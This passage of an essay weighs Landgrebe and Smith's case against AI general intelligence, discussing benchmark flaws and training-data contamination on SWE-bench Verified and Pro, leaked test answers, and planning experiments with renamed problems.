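Landgrebe and Smith also reject the argument that rising test scores show progress towards general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while similar models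 scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

They cite other signs of leaked answers. When researchers hid an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess what it was. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all settings.

However, many of the flawed programming tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. SWE-bench Pro also has longer and harder tasks, so leakage explains only part of the gap, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge. They also concede that a broken benchmark does not show that an ability is absent.

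Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", and cite Apple's puzzle experiments as early support. But accumulating errors explain much of the failure in those experiments. The best evidence against the prediction comes from tests whose answers could not have leaked into the training data. In the planning study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse on new problems when random strings replaced all the names.

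Such problems have fixed rules, however, and Landgrebe and Smith's main claim is about open-ended settings, where the evidence on both sides is thinner. They cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of what can happen when companies deploy code written by language models, but add that these models are very effective if people review the code carefully.

Landgrebe and Smith expect that machines would fail tests with constantly renewed data, which developers cannot optimise for. They are also confident that nobody can design a test that detects lasting reliability without becoming a target for optimisation. If they are right about that, no benchmark result could count against their thesis, and its support would have to come from the theory alone.
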